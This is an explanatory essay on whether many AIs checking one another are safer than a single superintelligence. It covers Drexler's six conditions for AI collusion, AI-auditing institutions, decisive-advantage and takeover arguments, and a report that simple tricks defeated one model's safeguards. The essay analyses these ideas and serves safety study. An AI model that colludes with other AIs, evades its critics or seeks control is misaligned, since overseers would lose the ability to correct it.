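# Whether a network of many AIs and humans is safer than a single superintelligent AI, and what this means for curbing AI research

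## One superintelligence, many AIs, and what it means to curb research

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who study the dangers disagree about what would make the result safe. Some hold that intelligence spread over many AI systems and many people is safer than a single system that surpasses everyone. Others reply that many powerful AIs are at least as dangerous as one. This disagreement affects policy because some people conclude from the danger that governments should ban or slow AI research. Stopping everyone looks attractive if the main worry is a single runaway system, but a rule that closes most laboratories and leaves a few at work could make matters worse if the worry is one party holding all the power.

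### Superintelligence, singleton and network

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) described an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition doesn't specify the hardware, so "one superintelligence" may well mean many networked computers. It does exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion matters because the arrangement that some writers propose as the safer alternative looks much like the scientific community or a market.

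A singleton differs from a superintelligence in that it is defined by who decides rather than by ability. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic without any AI. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that it spreads to everyone, its followers favour one another, and they can enforce it well enough for holdouts to gain by joining. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

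On this account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but nothing outside a singleton can correct it. A badly run state today loses people to emigration, falls behind its rivals and may eventually copy them. A bad singleton would face no such pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not end up forming a singleton.

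Other writers use the word more narrowly. Ramez Naam, who favours a "Plural" future of broad access to many AI models, uses "Singleton" to mean one ultra-powerful AI built by people who are both the most trustworthy and the first to succeed. An argument against such an AI is not necessarily an argument against a world republic.

The alternative to a single dominant system is a network of many people and many AI systems with different owners, all trading, cooperating, competing and checking one another. Such a network could itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with no member in command, if its members agreed on common rules and could enforce them on everybody.

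### Three senses of "distributed"

People who favour a network tend to call it distributed or decentralised, but both words conflate three separate properties. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to clear up the same confusion among software engineers in a 2017 essay, later republished by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). He asked how many physical computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system behaves like a single object or a swarm. It counts as a swarm if both halves would keep working after it was cut in two. A traditional corporation is centralised in all three respects. A blockchain runs on many computers that no single party controls, but it maintains one agreed record, so it is decentralised in the first two respects and centralised in the third.

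For AI, the corresponding questions are how many systems there are, how many parties control them, and how much the systems depend on one another. The cut-in-half test doesn't capture all dependence, because systems that never communicate can still share a fault. Buterin treats shared faults separately as common mode failure, which engineers also call common-cause failure. For example, four jet engines are safer than one, but not if they were made in the same factory and the same rogue employee tampered with all of them.

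Ten thousand copies of one company's model are many only in number. The company can alter or switch off all of them, and a flaw in the model's trained parameters is present in every copy. If the company publishes those parameters, the model becomes open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. The number of controllers then rises from one to perhaps thousands, but the copies still share the flaw, at least until users fork the model (run their own copies separately, for their own ends) and change it substantially. Three companies that each train a model from scratch produce far fewer systems, with fewer controllers than the open-weight model has. Their models probably share fewer errors, though the companies may well use similar methods and much the same training text.

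Counting owners can also overstate how independent they are. Buterin observed that the people behind some 90% of Bitcoin's mining power were coordinated enough to turn up at the same conference, which is hard to reconcile with any safety argument that treats them as independent. The parallel worry about AI is that systems could collude, meaning they would cooperate against the interests of the people they serve.

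### Four routes to catastrophe

Whether many systems are safer than one also depends on the type of catastrophe. In the most familiar scenario, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) takes over. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the standard reasoning that power and resources help with a wide range of goals, so a capable system with almost any wrong goal has reason to gather them. Humanity would lose control of its future and might die out.

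The paper also argues that success with alignment creates another danger, which is that a small group could seize power. A fully aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would pursue the goals of some humans. Those humans would hold more concentrated power than anyone before them, and plausibly nobody should be trusted with that much.

*Misalignment or misuse?* classes this as misuse. It is better to separate it from the misuse of a system that anybody can obtain, because the remedies conflict. Wide access makes a monopoly harder to hold, but it also helps lone criminals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this separation, listing engineered pathogens and automated attacks on infrastructure as misuse and the concentration of power as a systemic risk. Misuse by outsiders is also the easiest danger to put a price on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight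 models*, a running collection of measurements, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

People could gradually lose influence without anyone attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe an economy in which labour's share of income drifts towards zero, AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and markets serve AI-driven activity rather than human wants. GDP could grow throughout, and people need not become poorer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this could happen even if every system did just what its user intended, since competition and failed coordination may push people to hand over more. Kasirzadeh describes a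 rougher version, in which AI erodes economic and political systems until collapse becomes likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in both accounts. It is also hard to say when delegation becomes disempowerment, since people delegate constantly while keeping ways to change the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts the loss as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

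These dangers do not increase and decrease together. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that some may even be anti-correlated, since evidence that a misaligned takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely, presumably because an obedient AI is more useful to someone who wants to abuse it. A world government with a monopoly on advanced AI might be very good at stopping engineered plagues, but its citizens might have no way of removing it.

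### Turchin's four global solutions

Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risk, and his co-author David Denkenberger arranged the proposed remedies by the number of AIs they involve. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, begin by separating local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Alignment is local. It does nothing about the unaligned system that somebody else builds next year. They find four kinds of global solution:

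1. No AI. Governments ban the technology, or someone otherwise prevents its use.
2. One AI. The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another.
3. A net of AIs. Many AIs hold one another in balance and act as police against any rogue.
4. Humans inside AI. People become part of the superintelligence or merge with it.

They call a ban immoral and ineffective. Their practical objection is that enforcing it everywhere would take an agency with powers so swift and forceful that it would amount to a world government for containing AI, which might itself be a singleton.

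The one-AI solution could be violent. If an American AI set out to prevent the creation of a Chinese one, that would be an act of war, and rivals who saw it coming might strike first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a gentler version, an "AI Nanny" somewhat above human level that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep order while people work out how to build something better. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a safe nanny would require solving almost all the problems of making a safe superintelligence.

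Turchin and Denkenberger compare the net to an immune system. Its members together are much more intelligent than any one rogue member, so they could hold it back, as the body's cells together can hold back a cancer. Their different goals also protect against a mistake in any single design, although some members may have goals that are bad for people. The net could consist of two AIs in a cold war, a few dozen resembling nation-states, or billions resembling individuals. If AI took longer to pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it (a slower takeoff), more AIs would exist side by side. They call the outcome a "Multipolar Singleton" and don't settle whether it would be stable or would end in war or in the dictatorship of one AI. They distinguish it from a market of AIs with no coordination of goals at all, which they compare to evolution and describe as more like an environment than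 an agent. Real networks could resemble either a Multipolar Singleton or such a market.

Putting humans inside AI might mean neural implants, copies of human minds running on computers, or companies and states that gradually absorb AI. The problem, which they take from Bostrom, is a "second transition", in which a stronger AI arises inside the system and no longer needs the people. That would again require AI police. Turchin's 2019 version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, keeps the four classes. Three of the five technical approaches it singles out as promising also lead back to AI policing.

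The scheme is useful, but it is mostly about how many AIs there are. Among the ways to increase their "number and diversity", Turchin and Denkenberger list making many copies of the first AIs. Copying increases the number of AIs but not their diversity, and if one company owns all the copies, copying doesn't spread control either.

### What counts as a curb

A curb is any deliberate limit on AI research, from a rule about what scientists may publish to a complete ban. In this debate, "research" usually covers three activities: finding out how to build better systems (research proper), using computing power, or compute, to turn a design and data into a particular model (training), and putting the model to use (deployment). Most curbs limit only one or two of these.

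| Curb | What it does | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Publication limits | Researchers withhold methods or results | Research |
| Access limits | A developer serves only chosen users, or keeps the weights private | Deployment |
| Licences and inspections | Developers need permission from a public body | Training or deployment |
| Limits on inputs | Governments restrict chips, data centres or electricity | Training, and research that needs large experiments |
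| Slower pace | Developers wait between models, or cap the size of training runs | Training |
| Pause | Developers stop for a set time, or until they meet a condition | Training, sometimes research |
| Ban on one kind of system | Nobody may build, say, an AI that improves itself | All three, for that kind |
| Full ban | Nobody may develop AI | All three |

Turchin and Denkenberger identified chip factories as the scarcest input to AI that could be limited, and counted about 200 of them worldwide. Closing them would stop the production of new computers, but they thought that enough machines to create AI probably existed already. They also mentioned informal curbs such as ridicule and stigma. An economic slump would not count as a curb, since nobody intends it, and they saw no measurable effect of the 2008 recession on the speed of AI development.

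The stages differ in how easily people can reverse them. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall a published idea or weights that strangers have downloaded. The stages are also merging. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, reports that Anthropic says its model Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. A laboratory that uses its newest model to help build the next one has deployed it without releasing it. A law about public releases would not cover that deployment, even though it may be the one that matters most.

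In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave only trusted defenders access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper was written five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and by then Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities. In the paper's tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI, measuring separately, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber abilities and places it six to seven months behind closed models. The access limit gave defenders a head start of some months, and it did not restrict research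 or training.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Across all abilities, the usual delay is a little shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured how far back one must go to find a publicly available closed model with the same score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the gap because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

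The leading AI companies are close together. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, differences well within the margin of error. The public scores show no sign of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Even so, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say that the "singularity", the moment when machines start to speed up their own development, is already here. Axios was more cautious in August, reporting that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and that no company had achieved full self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds stronger successors with minimal human guidance.

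Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places on 1 September and open-weight models in the next four. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter open-weight models. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders cannot retrace how the developers made them. A very large number of independent users therefore depend on choices that a few companies made in training.

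## Arguments that a network of AIs and humans is safer

In an October 2026 interview quoted in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would rather see a trillion slightly superhuman AIs join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He argued that society, for all its flaws, is robust because a great many people check one another and work together, and he thinks teams of AI agents could do the same. Altman calls this an intuition. Besides having many AIs, he wants developers to have real confidence that their models are aligned, and he wants people to stay in control.

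At least five other, more developed arguments also support the view that a network of AIs and humans is safer. They draw on economics, engineering, the history of intelligence, politics and the theory of complex systems, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Civilisation is already a superintelligence

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that civilisation, with all its people and machines, is already a superintelligence. They measure intelligence using a 1988 thought experiment by Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler, in which something in a box receives problems and rewards through a window and is judged by what it can solve. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and mostly ignore the reward. A box with a person in it solves a much wider range of problems, and a box with an industrial civilisation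 solves vastly more.

The next premise is that voluntary exchange keeps civilisation friendly to its members. Civilisation consists largely of parties who make requests of one another, and most of these dealings are voluntary. People enter a voluntary deal only if they expect to gain from it, so exchange tends, imperfectly, towards changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off, which economists call Pareto-preferred. Civilisation therefore tends towards what its members want, even though it has no goal of its own.

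The last premise is that nobody is likely to design anything better. Whoever writes the goal of a single superintelligence has to decide what people want, or ought to want. Philosophers have disputed that for thousands of years, and the designers would have to settle it before the technology arrived. Peterson and her co-authors conclude that people should strengthen and defend civilisation, and put new AIs to work inside it under many owners and for many purposes. They draw on Karl Popper, who thought political theory had wasted centuries asking who should rule instead of whether anyone had to. They think the search for a perfectly benevolent AI repeats that mistake.

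The paper's model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to rule out tyranny rather than design the best possible government. They set the parts of the government against one another and accepted that it would be slower as a result. For the everyday control of AI agents, the paper lists six techniques that already work between people and between programs: choosing whom to deal with, inspecting how they work, limiting what they can do, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation, and monitoring the results. Each makes up for gaps in the others. For example, limiting an agent's permissions does not stop it from abusing the ones it has if it profits from doing so.

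Bostrom would reject the first premise, since his definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. But the definition matters less than whether the controls that have worked on large institutions would also work on AI. Peterson and colleagues think these controls have already passed a test, because corporations and states are superintelligences of a kind and civilisation has survived them. However, every corporation and state so far has relied on people to do its work, and people can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. An institution that relied on AI instead would lack this check unless somebody built a new one, so the survival of civilisation up to now is fairly weak evidence that the controls would work on AI.

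The paper itself raises the most damaging objection, which is that exchange serves people only as long as they have skill or capital to offer. Once AI outdoes every human skill, people without capital will have nothing to trade and could gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. As a remedy, the paper takes up Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share and release it slowly, because hardly anyone has experience managing such an asset. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, even a modest stake would bring in a great deal.

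But a legal claim to part of the solar system is valuable only if somebody will enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property if the law let them make contracts, own things and sue, as companies do, because both sides would then gain far more from trading than from fighting. These rights might help with enforcement, but they don't remove the original difficulty, since the gains from trade shrink if people have little that AIs want.

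Peterson and her co-authors also concede that a fast takeoff, in which the first system could displace everything else before it had any rivals, is more likely than a slow one, in which machines join civilisation gradually. They answer that people who can give such an AI the right goal must also be able to stop it from taking over, and could then hand the breakthrough to many parties at once. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest. A laboratory without control of its AI could not safely share it or keep it, and one with full control could share it but would be strongly tempted to keep the advantage.

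The scheme depends entirely on secure computers, because AIs will keep to the rules only if nobody can break the software that enforces them. Some software this secure exists, such as the core of the operating system seL4, which has a mathematical proof of security that holds however clever the attacker is, provided that the hardware is sound. But in 2017 a safeguard that cost even 3% more was unlikely to be widely adopted. The paper predicted that programs able to discover unknown flaws by themselves would arrive before AGI, as they now have, and that existing systems would not withstand them. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), the interview that Parekh quotes, Altman says that new companies want to rebuild routers, operating systems and applications from the ground up, with AI making the work affordable. If they succeed, the scheme will have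 the secure computers that it lacked when Peterson and her co-authors wrote the paper.

### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler makes a more technical argument. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. He returned to this idea in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The argument's first premise is that superhuman results don't require a superhuman agent, since organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone. The second is that people can divide work among AI services in the same way and have the services check one another. These checks fail if the services collude, so the third premise is that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems. If all three are true, people can use superintelligent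 abilities without trusting any single system.

Suppose a city wants to rebuild its water supply. Several models compete to draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. People choose a plan, advised by other AIs that compete to find problems in the plans. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems monitor spending, progress and legal compliance, and report to people, who can change the plan. The arrangement might do superhuman work, but no part of it would be a superintelligent AI with a project of its own.

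The usual reply is that clever AIs would side with one another against the people. Drexler thinks that this treats "the AIs" as a single camp without explaining how they came to be one. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder:

1. The number of actors. Two systems need only each other's consent, whereas a plot among two hundred has to bring in far more parties. Designers have a reason to use many systems anyway, because a choice of competing proposals improves the answers.
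2. What one defector can do. Some plots work even if only half the members join. Others collapse as soon as one member talks. If a designer employs many critics and any of them can expose a deception, the plot has to be complete.
3. How alike the actors are. Systems with the same history and the same aims will find it easy to cooperate. It is harder for a proposer that gains when people accept its plan and a critic that gains by finding a flaw in it.
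4. Communication. Systems that can all exchange messages freely can strike a bargain. Designers can confine information to a few chosen channels, which also prevents accidental dependencies between components.
5. Repetition. Players who meet again and can see each other's moves are able to reward loyalty and punish betrayal. A model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier problems in effect makes a single move each time.
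6. Shared knowledge. Conspirators have to understand their situation and know that the others understand it too. Developers can train each system on what its own task requires and often leave out the wider circumstances.

The first three conditions depend on one another. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of reporting a given deception. If the critics act independently, all of them will stay silent about 35% of the time when there are ten, and about 0.5% of the time when there are fifty. If the fifty are copies of one model and always respond alike, they will all stay silent 90% of the time, as often as a single critic would.

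This is a problem because developers are building something rather different from what Drexler recommends. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which itself favours a network, describes agents that split into copies, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results. These copies start with the same history and aims, and they have to communicate to work together. Platforms like OpenClaw keep agents running on a computer for long periods, which brings back repeated interaction. General-purpose models also share knowledge, since they learn from enormous amounts of text, presumably including essays on how to stop AIs from colluding.

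Drexler's original analysis was about "oracles", systems that answer questions and don't act on their own. His conditions for avoiding collusion look achievable for oracles. They are harder to meet for agents on long jobs, which need memory and shared context to be useful, so commercial pressure will often push developers away from meeting them. This doesn't refute the argument, since people could still choose the safer design where the stakes are high. But Drexler's claim that collusion "can readily be avoided" seems too confident for systems that do more than answer questions.

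The design also protects only those who adopt it. Drexler acknowledges that even a perfect alignment method would not be enough, because the people who deploy AI may be incompetent or malicious. Safety therefore requires, he argues, a stable defence against whatever they build. He would use superintelligent systems to look for attacks and ways to stop them. Another gap is that the design leaves the choice of plan to whoever runs it, so a dictator could use it effectively for their own ends.

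Drexler concludes that if people can use untrusted systems safely, nobody should argue for restricting AI on the grounds that advanced systems are unusable without a breakthrough in alignment. He still wants alignment research, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful for defence.

### Institutions in which AIs check AIs

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a research team at Google, argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group rather than from a better individual brain. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not have to understand the economy that depended on them. They think today's AI continues this sequence because it learns from the record of human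 communication, and because even a single reasoning model appears to solve hard problems through a sort of internal debate. They infer that the next leap will also be social, involving billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and that safety depends mainly on building the right institutions.

Evans and colleagues call their proposal "institutional alignment". At present, developers mostly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They don't believe this can work for billions of agents. Courts can manage a large society's disputes because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and AI systems could fill similar roles. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether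 risk assessments by a government agency's AI were constitutional. Companies' AIs would check the government's in turn. Otherwise, they say, business graduates with spreadsheets would have to investigate trading platforms whose AIs collude in ways too complicated for people to follow.

The argument is right that somebody will need AI to inspect AI. Bariach and Law (2026) similarly argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough once agents start to collaborate. However, the historical premise supports less than it appears to, because it concerns how intelligence works, whereas safety depends on who controls it. A model that debates with itself has one owner, and a million agents may have just one too. The history is also not reassuring for anyone outside the group that makes the leap in intelligence, since humans, a social species, came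 to dominate all the others.

The comparison with a court also has a weakness. The paper holds that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can perform its role. That works for human courts partly because the judge and the attorneys are different people with different minds. If one model played every role, the judge, both attorneys and the jury would all have the same blind spots. A labour department could easily be in this position if it bought its auditor from the company that made the hiring software. Institutional checks therefore need something like Drexler's third condition, which may be the hardest to satisfy because only a few companies train the leading models.

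Evans and his co-authors warn that people who expect a single godlike machine will end up with policies against "a technology that may never exist". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a ban on something impossible does little harm in itself. It does harm if it also restricts useful research or distracts governments from the institutions they need, and a supporter of the argument would have to show that a particular law does one of these things.

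People can also want limits on AI without expecting a single superintelligence. Altman, for example, prefers a trillion AIs. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, but their proposal does not depend on there being only one dangerous system.

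### Concentrated power and the burden of proof

Ramez Naam makes a political argument. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, moved to the United States at the age of three and later spent thirteen years at Microsoft. He reasons from the following premises:

1. The over-concentration of power in one person, government or group caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century.
2. Plural societies have proved more resilient, and have done more for people's welfare and freedom.
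3. The case for a singleton rests on the fear of a runaway AI, and that fear comes largely from thought experiments.

Naam concludes that the burden of proof is on those who want a singleton, and that they need very strong evidence. He still expects accidents in a world with many AIs, and expects some people to use AI maliciously, as people have with every earlier technology.

In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argued that several competing laboratories are much better than one, even if they all keep their models closed, because competition makes a monopoly harder to sustain. Open-weight models make it harder still. Wide access also lets the people who run websites and other systems find weaknesses in them, and Naam would like everybody to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs. He thinks the proposed remedies for misuse are themselves a step towards totalitarianism.

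In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) raises the same complaint about Bostrom's suggestion that the world's governments might sponsor a small, isolated team to build the first superintelligence. He quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who asked who would then control this team and answered that it would be whoever had guns and money.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin criticizes a version with companies in place of governments, the writer Scott Alexander's "plan C". As Buterin describes it, the more careful AI companies race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful system safer, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. He finds this more thoughtful in tone than open calls for one country to dominate, but functionally almost identical, because in both cases people who are sure they are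 the good guys accelerate to arrive first. He says he has only medium confidence in his analysis.

A company that agrees with Naam and opposes monopoly may still act like a would-be monopolist because it fears that somebody else will win. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026) reports that Altman presented three proposals for developing superintelligence safely at a staff meeting. A Chinese summary of the report, Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), lists them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it can stop all the others. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single company, but he also told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while everyone waited for an agreement.

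One objection to Naam is that power may not stay spread out. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, sees two bad outcomes. In one, a handful of states and companies hold unimaginable wealth and power. In the other, everyone holds power and the result is worsening chaos, which makes a dystopia more likely. Chaos could do this because frightened people tend to accept emergency powers. Another objection is that "plural" can mean only a few AIs. Rodriguez, introducing an interview from September 2025, notes that a mere handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information that people see. That situation would fail Naam's test, which is whether almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and so would competition among four companies.

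The argument depends most on his third premise. The historical record is good evidence about dictators but a poor guide to whether a new technology could end humanity, because nobody would be left to record a case in which one did. Demanding strong evidence before taking precautions against an irreversible disaster may mean waiting until it happens. Naam could fairly answer, with Bostrom, that tyranny might be irreversible too. But then both sides fear something permanent, so a rule about who bears the burden of proof can't decide between them, and they would have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

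Naam more or less grants this. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would change it if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". His case for plurality therefore rests on the assumption that no such model is coming, or at least that nobody has yet given good reason to expect one. It doesn't show that many AIs could contain such a model.

### Open-ended intelligence and the global brain

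David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, question the idea of intelligence that most of this debate assumes. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they define intelligence as a process in which many different, dispersed agents interact and become increasingly coordinated. As the agents settle their differences locally, some of them combine into groups that behave as new individuals. The process has no predetermined goal. Weinbaum and Veitas see it in evolution, brain growth, slime moulds, beehives and human societies.

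Goertzel bases an argument about safety on this definition. The standard fear is of an AI that maximises a fixed reward, such as the number of paperclips in the universe, and destroys anything in its way. Goertzel's first premise is that the goals of intelligent beings change, as when a child grows up and comes to care about different things. The second is that a fixed goal would be a handicap in any contest, because a system free to create successors quite unlike itself would have more options than one that had to preserve its original aim. If so, the paperclip scenario is a problem with one way of building AI, not with superintelligence in general. Goertzel would rather have people take part in the growth of new intelligence than try to fix its goals in advance.

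The global brain is one form such growth might take. Researchers at the Brussels institute suggest that early AGI systems, narrower AIs and groups of people could link up into a single emergent network, which would become superintelligent before any individual program did. People would be part of the superintelligence from the start. This is similar to the fourth of Turchin and Denkenberger's solutions, humans inside AI.

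Goertzel argues that open-source development makes it more likely that several AGIs will appear in different places and for different purposes, forming a "balanced field" whose members have to coordinate. He writes that it is open to debate whether this averts disaster better than a single project, "though my guess is that it does". He gives no mechanism or evidence for this guess. He also has a stake in the answer, since he works on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and he admits that people with bad aims could fork its code and build killer robots with it. In the same review, he also defends his AI Nanny, which is close to the opposite arrangement, although he thinks something like it might emerge by itself from AI-assisted monitoring across the internet.

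Even if Goertzel is right about goals, it isn't clear that people are any safer, because an AI that can outgrow a bad goal can also outgrow a good one. Goertzel accepts that evolution, which is open-ended, is extremely cruel and wasteful, and that it sometimes replaces one dominant group with another quite suddenly, as when mammals took over from the dinosaurs. He hopes that people can steer towards a gentler transition, but open-endedness is no particular reason to expect one.

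Goertzel reports an objection to the global brain itself from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Human brains use very little of the computing power that their matter and energy could provide, so a network of people and machines would sooner or later have to hold back its machine part to keep the two in balance. If it didn't, the human part would presumably become too small to matter, and people would still be part of the superintelligence in roughly the way that a few old files are part of a computer.

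*The God Test*, an interview about a book of that name, raises a political objection too. It accepts that technology is pushing the world towards something a little like a global brain, with more international governance, but warns that authoritarians have always liked to picture society as a single organism, since a cell in an organism has hardly any freedom. It also warns that AI would give such rulers a powerful surveillance tool. Goertzel's balanced field has a related problem. He says its members might eventually fuse into some sort of "mindplex", which would leave no separate members to balance each other.

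### Which catastrophes the arguments address

The arguments differ in which of the four routes to catastrophe they address: a misaligned takeover, a seizure of power by a small group, misuse by outsiders, or a gradual loss of human influence. They apply roughly as follows.

| Argument | Mainly addresses | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation as superintelligence | Seizure of power; gradual loss of influence, if everyone owns capital; some misuse, if computers become secure | Misaligned takeover when takeoff is fast |
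| Services designed against collusion | Misaligned takeover | Seizure of power by whoever runs the services; misuse by people who choose another design; gradual loss, if people merely approve what the AIs advise |
| Institutions of AIs | Seizure of power; gradual loss of influence, while people keep real roles | Misuse outside the institutions; misaligned takeover, if the auditors share a fault |
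| Concentrated power | Seizure of power; some misuse, because defenders have good tools | Misaligned takeover; gradual loss through competition |
| Open-ended intelligence | Misaligned takeover by an AI with a fixed goal | Takeover by an AI whose goals change; seizure of power; misuse; gradual loss of influence |

The case that a network is safer is strongest for the risk of a seizure of power, where three of the arguments reinforce one another and history provides some support. For the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, the case depends almost entirely on Drexler, because only he explains step by step how systems that nobody trusts could keep one another in check. His explanation requires critics that differ from the systems they criticise, and people who can still ignore the advice they get without serious harm to themselves.

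## Arguments that a network is no safer, or less safe

Drexler's safeguards depend on having several AIs of roughly comparable strength and people who can still overrule them. Opponents of the network doubt that both conditions would last. Some expect one AI to become more powerful than the others, and some expect the AIs to make deals with one another at people's expense. Others think people could lose control even if the AIs stayed evenly matched and no one conspired.

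### One system pulls ahead

The best-known objection is that a network would be temporary. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and with it control of the world. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation that takes the other side, sets out his reasoning in roughly these steps:

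1. Takeoff is fast, so the leading AI becomes superintelligent before any rival comes close.
2. The leader keeps its secrets and grows efficiently. Employees leak plans and pursue their own interests, which large organisations find hard to prevent, but every part of an AI can have the same goal. A rival who learned the leader's method would still need time to switch to it.
3. The leader uses its advantage. People in that position may settle for less than total control, misjudge their chances or fail to agree among themselves. An AI that maximises a goal may have no such reasons to hold back.

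If all three steps are right, checks and balances among AIs would last only until the first one reached superintelligence.

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued about the first step. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his explanation that this means a local jump in ability over weeks or hours, not years or decades. The jump would leave one AI far smarter than anything else and able to produce decades' worth of new technology in a short time. The AI would do this by improving itself, with each version better at making the next.

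Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent things and each invention gives others a starting point. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he bases this partly on research into innovation, which finds that most progress comes from many small improvements and only occasionally from a big one. If AI is similar, no single project should be able to out-invent everybody else.

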